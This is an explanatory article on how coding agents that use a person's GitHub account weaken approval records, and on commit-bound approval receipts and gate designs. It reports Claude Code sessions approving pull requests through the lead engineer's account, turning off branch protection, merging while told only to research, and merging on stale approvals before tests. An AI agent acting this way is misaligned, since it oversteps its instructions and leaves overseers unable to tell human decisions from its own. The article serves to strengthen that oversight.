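In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured what happens when a coding agent has no separate identity. Manji is the technical lead and one of three engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. He ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through his own GitHub account. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent check of its security controls, and planned to use its approval records as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

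The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. At least 229 had explicit markers of coding agent involvement, and Manji inferred that agents were involved in another 428. He compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, which were available from mid-September. For each merge, he checked whether another account had approved the exact version merged and whether that version had passed the required test before the merge.

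| Period | Merges, without the dependency bot's | Approved and tested beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |

The apparently perfect result in the last row is misleading, because 71 of those 263 merges (27 percent) rested only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. From 28 September onwards, his account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all of those approvals.

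Manji made the decision himself for some of these 71 merges and had a session pass it on, and he left others to the session. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's records are identical in both cases. The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but one engineer reported also using review agents, checking their findings and deciding what to post.

The sessions could also change the rules they worked under, because Manji's account had administrator rights. During the transition, they turned off enforcement for individual merges, mostly under an emergency change that the team had recorded. Of the 17 merges into protected branches that lacked prior approval, 13 were approved afterwards and 4 never were. On another occasion, a session told to research and take no action merged two pull requests.

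On 14 October, a session combined seven pull requests on unprotected branches in 58 seconds. Six were merged with approvals for earlier versions and before their tests had started. The combined change then received a new approval and passed a test before it entered the main branch, as the team's rule intended.

Manji was both the author and the subject of this study of one small company, and he managed the two engineers he surveyed. The enforced period lasted only two weeks. The central finding doesn't depend on a large sample, though, because it is about what GitHub's records can establish, and any team that lets coding agents use people's accounts would have the same gap in its records.

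A locked SSH key would not have closed this gap, because the sessions submitted their approvals through the web API. With a read-only token, the other half of the two-credential design, GitHub would have rejected those approvals. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, counting approvals only from people who own the code, and letting only people change branch protection. He also suggests requiring someone other than the last pusher to approve the final version. Three days after the study ended, the company had not yet adopted these measures.

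Even a genuine human approval can let through a change that the reviewer accepted only conditionally. One engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes instead of approving.

### Approvals for one exact version

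An approval can also go out of date if a coding agent adds a commit after the review, because the person approved an earlier version of the code. GitHub can withdraw approvals automatically when this happens. At Bashi AI, it withdrew 106 approvals, on about a quarter of the pull requests from 28 September onwards.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, a manuscript dated July, propose a stricter form. Their system treats each approval as a receipt that names the person, the action, the target and the exact commit. With ∧ for "and", the receipt works only if:

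trusted person ∧ right target ∧ approved commit = current commit ∧ permitted action ∧ not yet used ∧ not expired

The receipt names a commit, which ties the decision to specific code in a way an SSH unlock can't. A new commit therefore invalidates the receipt, even if the pull request and branch name stay the same. The receipt also works only once, and permission to release a version for testing doesn't extend to production.

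Pang and colleagues use the method at MewDesign, which makes an AI design product. Their late-July audit found five pull requests that had reached an exact-version check. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. In one case, a new commit arrived after testing, and the system blocked reuse of the old approval and test results.

That is a single refusal, reported by the people who built the system, and they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to bypass it. A change can still happen between the check and the action. Their automation also writes through a person's GitHub account, so a receipt can identify the exact commit but leave doubt about who approved it. A team therefore needs separate identities as well as exact versions.

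Strict approval rules also take up people's attention. At MewDesign, the system rejected a person's approval because it contained extra words, and work waited two hours for a correctly worded one. At Bashi AI, 29 of the 106 withdrawn approvals had lapsed only because somebody updated the branch from main. An engineer there described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort", which is how approving becomes a habit. A team can reduce these repeat approvals by updating the branch before asking for review.

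A push gate could use the same idea. The developer would approve a commit identifier, and a proxy would forward a push only if it contained that commit and changed only the agreed branch. Neither Anthropic nor ghp describes such a check, but a proxy already receives the information needed to perform it.

### Where to put the decision

A developer who works beside one coding agent gains little from a proxy, because a locked key is simpler and a helper such as ghsudo can handle comments and pull requests. For agents that run unattended in the cloud, a proxy restricted to one branch and a human review at the merge work better, as long as test jobs that run before the review can't reach anything valuable. Staged writes suit routine tasks that strangers can trigger, such as sorting incoming bug reports, because the agent reading their text has no write access.

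| Gate | What the person sees | What happens before the decision | What the coding agent holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key unlocked on the developer's machine | The key and perhaps the requesting program; commits only if a separate dialog lists them | Nothing changes on the server | A read-only token | One unlock permits any push that the account can make |
| Write credential in a helper or proxy | The exact command in ghsudo; a proxy could show the repository, branch and commits | Nothing changes on the server if a person approves each write; with automatic rules, the push goes through | A read-only token, or a limited credential for the proxy | The helper or proxy is custom software guarding a powerful credential |
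| Staged writes | A draft pull request with the full change; nothing in advance for comments and issues | Filters and a second AI agent check the request, then a job pushes a branch or posts the text | Read permissions only | A person decides only where the configuration requires it |
| Review at the merge | The full change, test results and discussion | The branch is on the server, and automated jobs may have run its code | A credential that can push branches | An approval identifies an account, which a coding agent may be using |
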